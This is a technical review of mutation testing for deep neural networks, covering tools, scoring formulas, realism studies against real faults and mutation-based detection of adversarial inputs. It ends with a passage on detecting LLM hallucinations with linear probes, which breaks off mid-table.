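| Neurons | Shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, block its output, reverse the sign of its total before the activation function, or swap two neurons |
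| Layers | Deactivate a layer, add or duplicate one, or remove its activation functions |

The other proposal, MuNN, has five operators, all post-training. These replace or delete neurons, activation functions and parameters, according to *D-Score* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023). A later tool, DeepMutation++, keeps the eight post-training operators of *DeepMutation* and adds nine for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*).

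*DeepMutation* keeps only the test images that the original network classifies correctly. With thousands of images, almost every mutant gets at least one of them wrong, so the ordinary score would be close to 100% for good and bad test sets alike. The paper therefore counts classes. The tests kill a class of a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one of their images from that class:

mutation score = classes killed, added up over all mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes)

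If the tests kill nine of the ten digits in one mutant and five in another, the score is 14/20, or 70%.

To check that better tests get higher scores, the researchers compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with sets of the same size drawn about 80% from one class. The even sets scored higher in every comparison. However, the formula nearly guarantees this result, because it counts classes and the uneven sets contain few images from nine of the ten classes.

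The score also depends on chance. Kim and colleagues used the operator that reverses neurons to make two mutants of the same digit classifier. One mutant was 44 percentage points more accurate than the other, because the tool chooses the neurons at random.

### DeepCrime

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, objected that none of the existing mutation operators came from mistakes developers make. They reviewed three published studies of real faults, which drew on programming forums, code repositories and interviews with developers. They discarded faults that crash the program, since any test would detect those, and derived 35 operators from the rest.

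Their tool, also called DeepCrime, implements 24 of the operators, all applied before training. Five alter the training data, for example by mislabelling images or making rare classes rarer. Others lower the learning rate, cut the number of passes through the data, or change the loss function, which measures the network's errors during training. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, but *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that real faulty networks can have several faults.

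Because training is random, DeepCrime trains the original network and the mutant repeatedly, 20 times each by default, and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set. The test set kills the mutant only if the two groups of accuracies pass two checks.

The first is a significance test. Its *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect, and it has to be below 0.05. The second check uses Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference with the ordinary variation between training runs:

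*d* = (mean accuracy of the original − mean accuracy of the mutant) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation within the two groups, and *d* has to be at least 0.5. This second check is meant to stop a tiny difference from counting just because an engineer trained enough networks to detect it. With 20 runs per group it adds little, because a *p*-value below 0.05 in a standard *t*-test already requires a *d* of about 0.64. It starts to matter only above about 30 runs per group.

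### One mutant and two test sets

This example uses invented figures and five training runs instead of 20. The network is again the pedestrian classifier trained on day and night images, and the mutant is a copy trained without half of the night images. One test set contains only day images, and the other contains both kinds. The table shows the accuracy of each network.

| Training run | Daylight tests: original | Daylight tests: mutant | Mixed tests: original | Mixed tests: mutant |
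|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Mean | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% |

The standard deviation is 0.32 percentage points in every column. On the daylight tests the means differ by 0.1 points, *d* is about 0.3 and a *t*-test gives a *p*-value of 0.63, so the mutant survives. On the mixed tests the means differ by 0.8 points, *d* is about 2.5 and the *p*-value is 0.004, so these tests kill the mutant. An engineer who had done only the third training run would have seen no difference on the mixed tests.

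To turn this into a score, the engineer repeats the procedure with different shares of the night images removed. Suppose the mixed tests kill every mutant with at least 20% removed, and the daylight tests kill only those with at least 80% removed.

Humbatova and colleagues compare these results with what the training images themselves can kill, because a network is most sensitive to the images it learned from. Suppose the training images kill every mutant with at least 10% removed. They set the milder mutants aside as likely equivalent. The mutation score is then the share of the remaining range that the tests also kill:

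mixed tests: (100 − 20) / (100 − 10) = 89%

daylight tests: (100 − 80) / (100 − 10) = 22%

DeepCrime finds each threshold by binary search. It tries the strongest mutation first, then the middle of the range, and keeps halving the part that must contain the threshold. In this example, it needs six settings to locate the 20% threshold to within five points. At 20 trainings per setting, that is 120 trained networks for one operator. The DeepCrime study needed 13,400 retrainings for five networks.

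It also measured how trivial the mutants were. For each training image, the researchers calculated how often the original network was right and the mutant wrong, and called a mutant trivial if the average was at least 90%. Only 13 mutants met this strict standard, and 12 of them had a different loss function.

The choice of test images can greatly change the mutation score. In *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021), the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images scored 100%, but the 4,813 images that the network classified with a confidence of exactly 1 scored only 12%. These easy images could not even kill a mutant trained on about a tenth of the data.

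### MuFF and other ways to save time

MuFF, the tool that Kim and colleagues developed, keeps DeepCrime's statistical rule but avoids retraining the mutants. It starts with 20 trained copies of the original network and alters their weights. Its first operator, the weight inhibitor, picks 5% of the weights at random and shrinks each one:

new weight = old weight × (1 − *λ*)

If *λ* is 0.25, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The second operator, the neuron inhibitor, does the same to the outgoing weights of selected neurons. Neither operator can reverse a weight's sign, a change that DeepMutation++ sometimes makes and that can ruin a network. MuFF uses binary search to find a small *λ* at which the training images can still kill the mutant, so that the mutant is hard to kill but probably not equivalent.

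The stability check makes sure that a mutant's average accuracy doesn't depend too much on which weights MuFF happened to pick. MuFF makes one mutant from each of the 20 networks and calculates the relative standard error of their accuracy:

relative standard error = standard deviation / (√(number of mutants) × mean accuracy)

If the standard error of the mutants' average accuracy is 5% or more of that average, MuFF makes another 20 mutants and checks again, up to a total of 100. Suppose the mutants' accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The relative error is 7.5% with 20 mutants, 5.3% with 40 and 4.3% with 60, so MuFF stops at 60. The check is fairly loose, since 20 mutants with an average accuracy of 95% can pass it even if their accuracies have a standard deviation of 21 points.

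Kim and colleagues measured how long each tool took to generate one mutant, in seconds.

| Network | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 13 | 204 | 1,212 |
| Speaker recognition | 19 | 255 | 18,549 |
| Direction of gaze | 14 | 170 | 22,445 |
| Steering angle | 44 | 726 | 39,976 |
| Average | 23 | 339 | 20,545 |

MuFF took less than six minutes on average and DeepCrime took almost six hours, which makes MuFF 61 times faster. The speedup ranged from 6 times for digits to 132 times for gaze, so the time an engineer saves depends heavily on how long the network takes to train.

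Kim and colleagues also compared how well the tools distinguish strong test sets from weak ones. They measured sensitivity, which is the drop in mutation score from the strong set to the weak one, as a share of the strong set's score. Averaged over the four networks, it was 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. The comparison somewhat favours MuFF, because they chose to alter 5% of the weights after trying several values on the same networks. They also gave an operator a sensitivity of 100% if it produced usable mutants with the strong set but none with the weak one, and in some preliminary runs this happened only because the mutants were unstable.

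Other researchers save time when testing the mutants by reusing calculations. Suppose a network has ten layers, and 100 mutants differ from it only in layers seven to ten. The first six layers give the same results for every mutant, so they can be calculated once per image and reused. Testing all the mutants then takes 406 layer calculations per image instead of 1,000. Ghanbari and colleagues built a tool that does this, proved that it leaves the mutation score unchanged, and measured an average saving of 45%.

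Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, tested two ways to speed up mutation analysis. Mutating groups of similar neurons together cut the time by 70%, but the mutation score was off by 27% on average. Testing one representative from each group of similar mutants cut the time by 35%, with an average error of 2%.

None of these shortcuts removes the need to retrain a pre-training mutant. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to predict the result of retraining instead. They collected 25,252 pairs of original classifiers and retrained mutants, and used some of the pairs to train a network to predict how a given mutation would change each weight. On nine classifiers left out of its training, the predicted mutants partly reproduced the behaviour of the retrained ones. So far the method covers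 only simple, fully connected networks.

### DeepMetis

If a mutant survives, an engineer needs new tests to kill it. DeepMetis, a tool by Riccio and colleagues, creates them by evolutionary search. It makes small random changes to a set of inputs, keeps the most promising inputs and repeats the process.

To make a new digit, the tool traces an MNIST image as a set of curves and moves one of the points that define them. The result looks more like handwriting than an image with individual pixels changed. The tool then gives the digit to one copy of the original network and five trained copies of the mutant. The ideal digit is one that the original classifies correctly and the mutants misclassify.

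The search tries to minimize a score summed over the mutants. A mutant that classifies the digit correctly adds its confidence in the right class minus its confidence in the runner-up, and one that misclassifies it adds −1. For example, three mutants that are right by margins of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and two that are wrong give a total of 0.8 − 2, or −1.2. A second measure rewards digits that differ from those the tool has already saved, so that the tool doesn't keep producing the same one.

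Riccio and colleagues started from deliberately weakened test sets because the full sets already had mutation scores of 100% for a network that recognises digits and 92.5% for one that estimates where an eye is looking. Their tool, DeepMetis, generated an average of 19 new digits or 517 new eye images per mutant, which raised the average mutation score from 2% to 89% for digits and from 29% to 68% for eyes. A person may have to check the labels of the new images, since an altered 3 can end up looking like an 8.

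A high mutation score is weaker evidence when the tests were created to kill those same mutants. Riccio and colleagues therefore left out one mutant at a time, added the images generated for mutants from other operators, and checked whether the larger test set killed the omitted mutant. It was killed in 82% of runs. Most of the failures came from a few mutants. One mutant of the gaze model, trained without 46% of its data, survived in nine runs out of ten.

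### What a high score means

A high mutation score means that the tests detect most of the artificial faults used to calculate it, not that the network is correct. The full MNIST test set scored 100% with DeepCrime, but the network still misread about 1% of the digits.

*DeepMutation* reports a separate mutation score for each class, and adding these up gives an approximate score for each whole test set.

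| Network | Test images | Network's accuracy | Mutation score of the tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | MNIST | 97.0% | 85% |
| B | MNIST | 98.7% | 56% |
| C | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 90% |

The least accurate network has the tests with the highest score. This is possible because the method discards every test image the original network gets wrong. DeepCrime keeps those images but measures only the difference between the original and the mutant, so a network that is right 70% of the time can also have tests that score 100%.

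The same test images score 85% on network A and 56% on network B, so the score depends on the network and its mutants as well as on the tests. Network B may tolerate small changes better, which would make its mutants harder to kill. An engineer can use the score to compare two test sets for one network, but not test sets for different networks.

Another limit of DeepCrime's score is that it ignores mutants that the training images cannot kill. Suppose all the training images show people in summer clothes, and a mutation makes the network worse only at recognising people in winter coats. The training images don't kill this mutant, so DeepCrime treats it as likely equivalent and leaves it out. The tests can then score 100% even if they include no images of people in winter coats.

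Zhang and colleagues criticise mutation scores for not showing what a test set lacks. The criticism is fair for a single overall score, especially if the mutants were made by adding random noise to the weights. A list of surviving mutants can be more useful, because a mutant such as the one trained without night images suggests which images to add to the test set.

### Using mutants to flag suspicious inputs

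Mutants have a separate use while a network is running, when there is no right answer to compare with. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, give the same image to many slightly mutated copies of the network and calculate the label change rate:

label change rate = copies that give a different label from the original / all copies

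If the original network labels the half-hidden pedestrian as a traffic cone and 30 of 100 copies give another label, the rate is 30%. Wang and colleagues mutate the network after training and keep only copies with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. Because these copies still classify most images correctly, a high rate suggests that the image is unusual.

They made 500 copies, each with a small share of the neurons reversed (1% for MNIST and 0.3% for CIFAR-10), and measured the average rate for three kinds of image.

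| Kind of image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctly classified | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Misclassified, not altered by an attacker | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Adversarial, depending on the attack | 12.1–50.8% | 10.4–30.8% |

On average, about 6 of the 500 copies changed the label of a correctly classified digit and about 73 changed the label of a misread one. Wang and colleagues think this is because most adversarial images lie close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Each mutation moves the boundary a little, which can put nearby images on the other side.

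This explanation also suggests that the method will miss mistakes on images far from the boundary. If the network's activations for a crouching road worker are typical of a traffic cone, most copies will still label the image a cone. Images near the boundary also tend to have a low MSP, so the label change rate may add little information beyond MSP. An engineer would have to measure the gain, as with any other internal signal.

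The method runs the 500 copies one at a time and stops early if a statistical test shows that the rate is above or below a chosen threshold. On average it detected 96.4% of adversarial digits after about 74 copies, and 90.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images after about 86. At SMIRK's minimum speed of ten images a second, 74 copies per image would mean running a network 740 times a second.

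## Do artificial mutants behave like real faults?

A mutation score measures how many artificial faults a test set detects, but an engineer wants to know whether the tests would detect real ones. For ordinary programs, inferring this from the score depends on two assumptions from 1978.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, so real mistakes should resemble small changes to a correct program. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that detect every simple fault will also detect more complex ones. In the stopping-distance program, the test with distances of 10 and 20 metres kills the mutant with the minus sign. It would also detect the more complex fault of leaving out the reaction distance and calculating the braking distance in feet.

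There is good evidence for the coupling effect in ordinary software. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several extensive studies that all conclude it exists. Ahmed and colleagues cite others that used real bugs. In one, test sets with higher mutation scores detected more real faults in Java projects. In another, tests written to kill mutants detected real bugs in production systems at Google.

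The competent programmer hypothesis has weaker support. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* describes the existing evidence as inconclusive, and in its own experiments even chains of standard mutations failed to reproduce most real faults. A mutant can still be useful without resembling a real mistake, as long as the same tests detect both.

### Which part of a neural network is the program?

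*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) argues that neither assumption carries over easily to neural networks, because it is unclear what counts as the program and what counts as a test. The paper compares training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes enough of them. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained network to the program, and the labelled training images to the tests.

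If so, mislabelling some training images changes the tests, not the program, which is not mutation testing in the usual sense. The same objection applies to the earlier mutant trained without night images. A change to the training script is ambiguous, since the script could be the program or only a specification for it. Post-training mutations clearly alter the program, but Panichella and Liem consider some of them unrealistic, because training adjusts weights by a fixed procedure and would never duplicate a layer.

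It is also hard to say when a network is nearly correct. An ordinary program should pass all its tests, but developers don't want a network to fit its training data perfectly, because a network that does has probably memorised examples instead of learning a general rule. Simple and complex mutants are just as hard to tell apart, because retraining an unchanged network can alter its weights throughout, and the effect of changing one neuron depends on which neuron it is. Some serious mistakes, such as collecting a biased set of photographs, don't resemble a small change, because no single photograph shows the bias.

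The best reply is that the comparison with ordinary programs doesn't have to be exact. People choose the training data and write the training script, and mistakes in either can make the network worse. If test sets that kill mutants also detect networks with real mistakes, the mutation score is useful whatever terms we use. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) defends post-training mutations in a similar way. Nobody designed these mutations to copy human mistakes, so they should be judged by whether the score predicts how many faults the tests detect. This answers the objection about definitions, but it makes the value of mutation testing depend on experiments with real faults.

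### Comparing mutants with 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues ran such an experiment for their December 2025 study of mutant realism. From four public collections with 221 faults, they kept 86 that they could reproduce and that did more than crash the program. Nineteen were in training data, such as duplicates and missing values, and 67 were in training programs, such as an unsuitable activation function or learning rate.

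For each fault, they trained the faulty network and a corrected one, then made mutants of the corrected one. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 pre-training mutants per fault. DeepMutation++ produced a median of 30 post-training mutants per fault with its default settings, and 16 with settings that ranged from the default to the most aggressive.

They trained each model five times and compared each faulty or mutated copy with a corrected copy. The killing probability of a test image is the share of these pairs in which the corrected copy classifies the image correctly and the other copy does not. Two measures then compare the killing probabilities of a mutant with those of the real fault:

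coupling strength = sum of the smaller probability for each image / sum of the mutant's probabilities

behavioural overlap = sum of the smaller probability for each image / sum of the larger probability for each image

Suppose a developer trained the pedestrian network with the wrong loss function, and the mutant is a copy of the corrected network trained with a lower learning rate. The figures for these four test images are invented.

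| Test image | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian at night | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian behind a van | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Child at dusk | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Traffic cone by day | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57, and the overlap is 0.8/3.0, or 0.27. Coupling strength measures how far the images that kill the mutant also reveal the real fault. Overlap also counts images that reveal the real fault but don't kill the mutant, such as the child at dusk. A mild mutant that affected only the night image, with probability 0.2, would have a perfect coupling strength of 1 but an overlap of only 0.08.

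For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues took the median over all the mutants of each type. The table shows how often the pre-training mutants had the highest median.

| Collection | Kind of fault | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CleanML | Data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | Program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
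| Total | | 86 | 56 | 64 |

These totals slightly overstate how well the pre-training mutants did, because Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie as a win for these mutants. They name seven faults for which both measures were close to zero, often because nearly all the networks classified every test image correctly. Even if all seven were ties, the pre-training mutants would still come first for 49 faults by coupling and 57 by overlap. The rule for ties doesn't affect the statistical tests, which compare the medians themselves and show a clear advantage for pre-training mutants on both measures (*p* < 0.001).

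The pre-training mutants were more realistic than the post-training ones but still not very realistic. The best pre-training operators reached a median coupling strength of only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the best post-training operator, which blocks a neuron's output. Median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25 for the pre-training operators and below 0.20 for the post-training ones.

High coupling can also be misleading. One of the three operators with the highest coupling removes the validation set, the images developers use to check progress during training. Its overlap was only middling, and when Ahmed and colleagues later repeated the mutation with the random choices in training held fixed, it left the weights unchanged in 13 of 17 networks. A mutation with so little effect may have high coupling because the few images it affects are difficult ones that almost any disturbance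 would make the network misclassify.

Coupling and overlap were lower for faults in the data than for faults in programs. In CleanML, overlap stayed below 0.4, whereas a few mutants came close to 1 for program faults. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that existing operators don't imitate real data problems well. DeepCrime can delete or mislabel examples, but real datasets also contain inconsistent entries and duplicates. CleanML has no definitive corrected data, so the researchers tried several cleaning methods and treated the best-performing result as correct. A different choice could have changed the measured overlap.

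This is a problem for safety work, where unsuitable training data is a major concern. A mutant trained without night images can still reveal that a test set also lacks them, but the 19 data faults give little reason to think that tests with a high score on such mutants would detect other mistakes in the data.

### The cost of realism

Pre-training mutants require far more computation than post-training ones. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured the difference on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Mutation analysis of the same test sets took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, over 150 times as long. They tried only this network because of the computation required, so the ratio could be quite different for other networks.

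They then asked whether the mutants that take less computation are good enough to predict how many faults a test set will detect. Their method, TEASMA, first collects the training images that the network misclassifies and groups similar ones into clusters. It treats each cluster as one fault, assuming that the network misclassifies its images for the same reason. A test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster, so a test set with images from 30 of 40 clusters has a fault detection rate of 75%.

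TEASMA draws 300 subsets of the training images for each subset size and calculates the mutation score and fault detection rate of each subset. It fits a curve to these pairs and uses it to predict a new test set's detection rate from its mutation score. It also gives a range of likely values for that rate, so an engineer can decide whether the test set is good enough before paying people to label it.

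For eight combinations of network and image collection, the predicted rates explained at least 94% of the variation in the actual rates, and the typical error was 9 percentage points. Two other ways of rating test sets had typical errors of 17 and 18 points. One of them measures how far the test images' activations lie from those of the training images.

Part of this accuracy may come from the size of the test sets. A larger set kills more mutants and also contains images from more clusters, so the two numbers would rise together even if mutants were unrelated to faults. Size probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, because the other two ratings also tend to rise with size but predicted less well.

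The relationship between the mutation score and the detection rate was usually far from linear and varied greatly between networks. A mutation score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the tests detect 80% of faults. To estimate the detection rate from the score, an engineer has to fit a new curve for each network and again after every update. The score also depends on the formula used. In one example, four images of digits score 100% if one misclassified image is enough to kill a mutant, but 25% under *DeepMutation*'s rule of counting classes.

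TEASMA also uses "fault" in a different sense from the realism study. Its clusters are weaknesses of the original network, closer to functional insufficiencies than to mistakes in a training script. A good result shows that the test set contains most of the kinds of image the network is known to get wrong, but not that the tests would detect a wrong loss function. TEASMA assumes that the test images resemble the training images, so, like DeepCrime's score, it can't reveal a weakness with winter coats if the training images include no winter coats.

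### Predicting the effect of retraining

TensorMutation, which Ahmed and colleagues presented in November 2026, avoids this cost by predicting the weight changes that retraining would produce.

TensorMutation's predictions are rough. On the nine classifiers left out of its training, the median similarity in direction between the predicted and actual changes was 0.227, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The overall error was slightly larger than if TensorMutation had predicted no change.

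Ahmed and colleagues then measured how well TensorMutation's mutants overlapped with 12 real faults. As a control, they changed the weights by the same amount as TensorMutation, but in random directions. The *p*-values in the table are corrected for the three comparisons they made.

| Source of the mutants | Median overlap with the real fault | Faults on which TensorMutation did better, worse or the same | *p*-value |
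|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | – | – |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 8, 2, 2 | 0.322 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.117 | 9, 1, 2 | 0.168 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 9, 1, 2 | 0.018 |

Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ is statistically significant. TensorMutation did better than random changes on nine of the ten faults where the results differed, which suggests its predictions help, but there are too few faults to be sure. Its one loss was on a fault that caused only seven kills across all five copies. The two ties could show almost nothing because one test set had only seven inputs and the other had 200 inputs but only two different ones.

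The result for random changes also raises doubts about DeepCrime. Random changes don't imitate human mistakes, yet their median overlap was twice that of DeepMutation++ and nearly as high as DeepCrime's. This is most likely because many different disturbances affect the same difficult images. The realism study had no random control, so some of the overlap it found may have the same cause.

Apart from any lack of realism, DeepCrime's overlap may also be low because its mutants are often much milder than the real faults. It looks for mutants that tests can kill, but not too easily. If a mutant causes 10 kills and the real fault causes 100, their overlap can't exceed 0.1, even if the fault produces all 10 of the mutant's kills. For four of the faults, this limit was between 0.008 and 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to notice and report faults with large effects,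 so the collections of real faults may contain too many severe ones.

Mild mutants are poor substitutes for severe faults for testing a repair tool, but they may be better for judging a test set, since tests that detect a small loss of accuracy should easily detect a larger loss on the same images. If so, coupling strength is the more relevant measure, and overlap makes DeepCrime look worse than it is.

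### Selecting operators

Making fewer mutants also reduces the work. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026) looked for operators and settings that produce realistic, hard-to-kill mutants. They measured realism by overlap with the real fault. A mutant counts as hard to kill if few test images kill it and those images kill few other mutants.

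How hard the mutants were to kill was largely independent of how realistic they were. In DeepFD, about a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both measures, a quarter were below it on both, and the rest were above it on only one. An engineer who keeps the mutants that are hardest to kill therefore won't necessarily get realistic ones.

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues used three of the collections to choose the settings. They kept a group of similar settings if at least 25% of its mutants were at or above the median on both measures. Using only the settings they kept reduced the number of mutants for the fourth collection, defect4ML, from 4,939 to 2,194 (55.6%). The share of mutants that were good on both measures rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, and the medians hardly changed.

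The method therefore saves a lot of work but improves the mutants only slightly. Nearly three quarters of the remaining mutants still fall short on at least one measure. If the method reduced the time for LeNet-5 by the same proportion, the 123 hours would fall to about 55, still far more than 49 minutes.

Selecting for both qualities can also remove useful mutants. The method drops the operator that changes the number of passes through the training data, presumably because its mutants were too easy to kill. The realism study ranked that operator among the best for both coupling and overlap, so it is probably worth keeping when mutants need to stand in for real faults.

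### Few faults and small networks

All of this evidence comes from a small number of real faults, because most are hard to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey of faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites where programmers share code and ask for help. The researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults.

Published collections have problems too. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* examined 490 faults from five collections, of which 305 were suitable for checking. A fault counted as realistic if its code, correction and training data all matched the original report and the data was not just random numbers. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4%) passed. The researchers then relaxed the data conditions for one type of fault, which gave them 90 faults to try to reproduce, and they reproduced 49.

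Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, made similar checks on DeepFD and also required the correction to improve the network by a statistically significant amount. Only 9 of DeepFD's 58 faults passed. The realism study used 25 DeepFD faults, all in classifiers. One of the nine that passed was in a network that predicts a number, so at most eight of the 25 can have passed the stricter checks. The others may still be useful examples of faulty networks, but they are less certain to represent mistakes that developers really made.

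Real faults are also more complicated than mutants. Seven of the nine combined several mistakes, and one involved the optimiser, loss function, batch size, activation function and number of passes through the data. Using DeepCrime's single-change mutants to judge tests for such faults therefore relies on the coupling effect.

The networks were mostly small. Those in the realism study had between 3 and 29 layers. The largest network that TensorMutation used had about 670,000 connections. Ahmed and colleagues left out three networks with 7 to 13 million connections because these networks needed too much memory and time. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested much larger networks, including one with 152 layers, but only with post-training mutants.

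All of these experiments on realism and fault detection used classifiers. A real fault in an object detector could make it miss a pedestrian instead of choosing the wrong class. Researchers would need a different rule for killing mutants before they could measure whether a detector's mutants behave like its real faults.

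## Do these techniques work on large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is still a classification, with one logit for every token in the model's vocabulary, but there is no single correct class when many different words could come next. The mistakes that matter are hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the documents supplied by the user don't support.

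Confidence is also harder to measure. A model might write "Hartford", "It's Hartford" or "The capital is Hartford", and each version takes a share of the probability although all three mean the same. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. One usual measure is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Another is self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer and the score is the probability of the reply "false". A third, semantic entropy, samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. In its simplest form, with *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on as the share of answers in each group, it is

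semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Ten answers that all name Hartford give 0. Five that name Hartford and five that name New Haven give 0.69.

Mutation testing largely loses its pre-training mutants, because hardly anyone could afford to keep retraining a model that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

### Linear probes

Most work on introspection in language models uses a linear probe. The hidden state *h* is the list of activations that one layer produces at one token, and there are 4,096 of them in a typical small model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the total into a probability that the statement is false:

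*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and *b* = −0.5. The total is then 1.5 and *p* is 0.82. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the average penalty, where the penalty for each statement is −ln(probability given to the right label). In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the statement is false and 1.70 if it is true. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and the probe adds almost no computation when the model runs.

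The labels have to come from outside the model. Azaria and Mitchell took theirs from tables of facts. The row for hydrogen gives the true statement that its atomic number is 1, and swapping in a number from another row gives the false statement that it is 34. Other researchers ask the model questions with known answers and automatically compare its replies with those answers.

Neither method works for a long answer that mixes true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to search the web for each name, date and citation in an answer and label it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Such labelling mistakes limit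 what a probe can learn and make its test scores less reliable.

### Two early studies

Azaria and Mitchell recorded the hidden states of two models as they read 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. They trained a small neural network, slightly more complex than a linear probe, to detect true statements from the hidden states for five topics, then tested it on the sixth. It was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it whether statements were true, it was right about 54% of the time.

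Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe works best when it reads the end of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe there from the last token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, while the best measure based on logits reached 0.75. With Llama 3 8B, the probe's lead over the best such measure was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

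Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on another, using ten datasets. The probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the logits alone, and even this result overstates how useful they would be. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because the signal was present but reversed, but an engineer with no labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse it.

### Invented names in long answers

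Obeso and colleagues produced some of the strongest results so far. They trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The third column shows the best score among perplexity, token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token) and semantic entropy. The last column is for a probe trained together with LoRA adapters, a small set of extra weights inside the language model.

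| Test | Kind of text | Best output measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact | Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Long medical answers, absent from training | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Short answers | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Mathematical reasoning, absent from training | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The gap between probes and output measures is widest on long answers. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.938 against 0.918) and semantic entropy matched it on mathematics, so output measures remain competitive for short answers. The LoRA probe still did best on both tasks, but its extra weights also change what the model writes, and training has to limit that change.

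At a false alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe catches 65% of the invented details in LongFact and the LoRA probe catches 72%. In an answer with 50 names and dates, five of them invented, the linear probe would flag about three of the five, along with four or five correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and answering "I don't know" whenever a score passed a threshold. Reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

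They also found that a probe on one model was nearly as good at finding errors in text that a different model had written, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe can't have been detecting traces of how the other model arrived at its answer, so part of what it measures must be how the text compares with what the model it was attached to has learned. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found something similar with trivia questions, where the largest model was usually the best detector whichever model had written the answer. This helps in checking a model whose hidden states are unavailable, but it makes the probe's role closer to that of a knowledgeable reader checking the text than to introspection.

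### How much better than confidence?

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, on 17 datasets and four models under the same conditions. The table compares SAPLMA's AUROC on Qwen3-8B with that of two measures that need neither hidden states nor training.

| Task | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA |
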